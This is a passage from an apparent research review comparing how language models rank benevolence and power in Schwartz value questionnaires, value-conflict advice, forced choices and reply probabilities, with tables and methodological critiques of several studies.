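| Gemini Pro | 1.56 (3) | −2.98 (18) | 4.54 | 1.52 (3) | −2.14 (18) | 3.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 (8) | −2.88 (19) | 3.50 | 0.74 (4) | −2.12 (19) | 2.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 (3) | −2.39 (19) | 3.26 | 0.80 (2) | −1.86 (19) | 2.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.90 (2) | −2.59 (19) | 4.49 | 1.14 (2) | −1.72 (19) | 2.86 |
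| Gemma 2 27B | 1.53 (1) | −2.70 (19) | 4.23 | 1.57 (1) | −2.30 (19) | 3.87 |

In the human data, caring scores 0.79 and dominance −1.40, a gap of 2.19. The gap is wider in all twelve model results, mostly because the models score dominance further below their own average. Caring usually ranks near the top, but it is first or tied for first in only three results. Tolerance, one of the universalism values, comes first in six.

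GPT-4 gave six values the same score when it played named people, probably because it gave all of them the top rating. Tied ratings cannot show which of the six it would choose over the others. Benevolence's rank also depended on the sampling temperature. When Gemini Pro played named people at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0, caring fell from third to thirteenth, while dominance came last.

The gaps are narrower with value anchors, partly because some of those characters were supposed to value power. An anchor raised the value it described and its neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and lowered the values opposite it. If the researchers used every anchor equally often, these effects should largely cancel in the average. The remaining order would then reflect how the model portrays people in general, which may differ from the priorities it follows when it is not playing a character.

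### Advice about conflicting values

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared language models' questionnaire answers with the advice they gave. They tested ten instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models first judged how well each portrait in the 40-item PVQ matched the guidelines they were trained to follow. They then read stories in which two values conflicted and explained in their own words what the people involved should do. The researchers wrote three story outlines for each of 12 pairs of values, and GPT-4o turned each outline into five versions, making 180 stories.

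GPT-4o also scored the answers, rating from 1 to 6 how much each answer's author resembled someone who strongly held each of the two conflicting values. The researchers centred the questionnaire and story scores separately, then calculated how much each value's score changed between the two. The table shows the six values with the largest or most relevant changes.

| Value | Opponents in the stories | Mean change from questionnaire to stories | Models that moved this way |
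|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | Security, conformity, tradition | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | Power, achievement | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | Benevolence, universalism | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | Power, achievement | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

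In the detailed results for the stories, power scores lowest in all ten models. Benevolence scores highest in six, ties with security for highest in one, and comes second or third in the other three. The gap between benevolence and power averages 3.8 points, about one point more than in the questionnaire.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models express broad ideals in the questionnaire and more practical priorities in concrete conflicts. But the two tasks also differ in subject, since the questionnaire is about the model's own guidelines and the stories are about what someone else should do. One benevolence portrait describes a person who is loyal to friends and devoted to people close to them. A model has no friends in the ordinary sense, so it may rate this portrait fairly low and still advise people to stand by their friends.

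The stakes in the stories are also unequal. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, in some versions from a heart attack. Even someone who generally cares more about success than about helping others would probably stop. In another, a country seeks regional dominance through a water project that will devastate ecosystems downstream. Someone could advise against the project without giving power a low priority in general. Helping the collapsed rival is also not a clear case of benevolence as Schwartz defines it, because the rival is not someone close to the athlete.

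The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. In a check on 150 answers, its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.75 on average, almost the same as the 0.76 between the human raters. But the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each value, and these correlations would not reveal a constant error that favoured benevolence over power. GPT-4o scored the questionnaire answers as well, so such an error would cancel out of the change between tasks unless it affected only the longer advice.

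The ranking is harder to interpret because benevolence was paired only with power and achievement, so no story tests whether a model would put it above security or universalism. These pairings alone do not explain why benevolence rose, because universalism was paired with the same two values and fell.

They may still explain part of the change. The published figures imply that universalism was about a point ahead of benevolence in the questionnaire but 0.2 points behind in the stories. If both values were nearly always chosen over power and achievement, both would get similarly high scores. Benevolence would rise to that level and universalism would fall to it, even if the models' priorities had not changed.

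### Forced choices and assigned roles

The models gave open-ended advice in the stories, so they could suggest a compromise. Zhang and colleagues also turned the stories into emergencies in which the model had to prioritise one named value and sacrifice the other. Compared with the open-ended advice, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. Benevolence and power showed no consistent change, as only six models moved in the more common direction for each. The prompt introduced the emergency and the forced choice together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

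Giving the model a role changed power's low position much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score for power rose from −1.61 to 2.42 when it advised as a character who favoured power, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from −1.95 to −0.42. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max both put power first when told to follow it as their single supreme principle, so instructions can override the usual hierarchy.

Models were more reluctant to praise power than benevolence. The researchers asked them to discuss the benefits of each value, then its possible harms, and GPT-4o rated the attitude in each answer from −2 to 2. Power averaged −0.06 even when the prompt asked about its benefits, while benevolence averaged 0.24 when the prompt asked about its harms. This contrast could reflect the models' priorities, or it could arise because the prompts named the values and the word "power" sounds worse than "benevolence".

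### Questionnaire answers and likely replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that rate benevolence highly are also more likely to give replies associated with it. They gave eight open-weight models the 40-item PVQ, then calculated how likely each model was to produce particular replies to everyday questions and personal problems.

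The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset by Han and colleagues that has 104 queries with five replies each. Its 681 human raters judged how similar each reply was to their own thinking and completed a values questionnaire. A reply counted towards benevolence if the raters' similarity judgements had a correlation of at least 0.30 with how much they cared about benevolence. The same rule applied to the other values, and one reply could count towards several.

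The researchers scored each reply by its log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero indicate more likely replies. The researchers averaged the scores for each value within each query, then across queries. The table shows the resulting ranks among the ten basic values.

| Model | Benevolence, PVQ | Power, PVQ | Benevolence, replies | Power, replies |
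|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1= | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1= | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 7= | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

On the PVQ, Qwen2.5-7B rated most portraits low, averaging only 1.7 across the ten values, while Qwen3-30B gave five values the maximum of 6. Both still scored power lowest.

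Benevolence stayed above power in the replies of all eight models, but power moved up in every one. Across all ten values, the order from the replies correlated with the PVQ order at only 0.31 on average. The 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ correlated with each other at 0.74. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaire scores alone are not good evidence of how a model will reply to users.

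Benevolence may rank high in the replies because of their length. If a model gives each token an average log-probability of −2, a reply of 80 tokens scores −160 and one of 100 tokens scores −200. Qwen2.5-72B's actual scores were −162 for benevolence and −198 for power. All the models received the same replies, so shorter benevolence replies would have raised the benevolence score in every model. When the researchers instead used the average log-probability per token, which reduces this problem, the mean correlation with the PVQ order fell from 0.31 to −0.04.

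The replies also show little sign of an underlying hierarchy. The value labels explained no more of the variation in scores than randomly assigned labels did. If a model consistently favoured benevolence, replies associated with benevolence should have received similar scores. The averages for benevolence and power come from partly different queries, so the gap between them may reflect the queries as well as the values.

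In people, the replies do measure something related to values. Raters' questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, even among raters whose data the researchers had not used to assign the labels. The weak agreement in models therefore cannot be explained simply by the two measures being unrelated.

Models may answer the PVQ consistently because its wording makes the values easy to recognise. Seven of the models judged whether items measured particular values. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.69 for PVQ items and 0.09 for Value Portrait items, which also included personality traits.

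Song and colleagues then rewrote the PVQ items to make the values less obvious. One benevolence item had described a person who wants to help the people around them, and the new version described someone who is the first person a friend calls when stranded at an airport. A power item about being rich was changed to describe wanting a house, car and watch that most people could never afford. The share of variation in ratings explained by the values fell from 0.53 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. Average agreement with the reply order rose from 0.31 to 0.42.

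The rewritten items make it harder to recognise which value is being measured, but they do less to hide which answer is more socially desirable. A friend who will help at an airport still sounds better than someone who wants an expensive watch. A model could favour the first portrait for that reason without recognising that it measures benevolence.

### The same responses rated and chosen

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of format. It used the same 5,144 situations for ratings, choices and free answers. Most situations had two possible responses, but 104, taken from Value Portrait, had five. The study tested 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Each model rated the responses separately on a six-step scale, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It also completed the 40-item PVQ.

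Seventeen configurations had complete enough data to compare ratings with choices. Each choice scored 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings had tied. The median configuration averaged 0.73, compared with the 0.5 expected if ratings and choices were unrelated. Ten configurations passed all the statistical checks across the four sources of situations. Ratings therefore predict many forced choices, but some preferences change with the format.

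The change can be large. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response offering support and financial advice, but a different response won every time in the paired comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

Chetvergov and colleagues compared value hierarchies by using other models to identify Schwartz's values in the responses. Benevolence ranked second in the ratings, fourth in the choices and first in the free answers. Power ranked eighth in the ratings and tenth in both the choices and the free answers. The order of all ten values was fairly similar between ratings and choices (median correlation 0.73) but less similar between ratings and free answers (0.43).

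The fall of benevolence from second to fourth is weak evidence that forced choice lowers its rank. The rankings are based on different numbers of models and depend heavily on how the values are identified. The main scoring method found a value in only 53% of the free answers. Where the researchers compared it with another method, the two agreed on the most prominent value only 31% of the time. None of the configurations had enough scored answers to meet the researchers' standard for comparing value profiles.

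Choices between written responses can also depend on things other than values. The order of the options significantly affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test this. In a separate test, models chose between their own earlier answer and the ready-made responses. On a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to +1 (always their own), the median score was 0.79 among the 17 configurations with enough data. Models may therefore favour a response because it resembles what they would write, whatever value it expresses.

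### Before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version can show whether later training changes the hierarchy. Song and colleagues did this with four pairs of models. Base models often fail to answer questionnaires properly, so the researchers calculated a rating from the probabilities that each model gave to the numbered answers.

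| Pair | Change in benevolence rating | Change in universalism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.003 | −0.09 |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | +1.05 | +1.06 |

Instruction tuning raised the benevolence rating by more than a point in three of the four pairs and hardly changed it in the other. The ratings are uncentred and the published comparison does not include power, so part of the increase could be a general rise in ratings.

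After instruction tuning, questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and the personality trait agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores for the models' likely replies rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the replies in similar ways across the four model pairs, but the values that rose were different from those that rose in the questionnaire.

The evidence on power comes from a single pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. When Zhang and colleagues asked both about the harms of power, GPT-4o rated the base model's attitude at −0.67 and the tuned model's at −1.35. In the emergency stories, power rose relative to the other values by 2.97 points in the base model but only 0.77 in the tuned one. This fits the idea that instruction tuning makes models' responses more wary of power, but other models may respond differently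 to training.

### Results by format

The table brings together the positions of benevolence and power. Ranks are out of ten unless it gives another number.

| Format | Benevolence | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR ratings, playing named people, temperature 0 | Caring 1st to 8th of 19 in six models | Dominance 18th or 19th of 19 | Rozen and colleagues |
| PVQ ratings, 40 items | 1st to 3rd in eight models | Last in seven, tied 7th in one | Song and colleagues |
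| PVQ ratings, 40 items | 3rd overall | 10th overall | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Ratings of separate responses | 2nd overall | 8th overall | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Choices between pairs of responses | 4th overall | 10th overall | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Free answers to the same situations | 1st overall | 10th overall | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Advice about value conflicts | 1st to 3rd in ten models | Last in all ten | Zhang and colleagues |
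| Probabilities of fixed replies | 1st in seven models, 2nd in one | 3rd to 9th | Song and colleagues |

Benevolence ranks above power in every row, although the rows differ greatly in content and scoring. Power ranks last less consistently when the scores are based on the probabilities of replies, the only format in which the model doesn't describe itself, judge a response or give advice. Text length also affects this format the most.

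The table has no row for ranking, best-worst scaling or desirability matching. Zheng and colleagues gave models a Q-sort but did not report where the models placed each value, and Okada and colleagues used matched pairs to measure personality rather than values. No study seems to have given the same model the same Schwartz items both as ratings and as rankings or best-worst choices, so we can't tell how much of the variation between rows comes from the response format and how much from differences in content.
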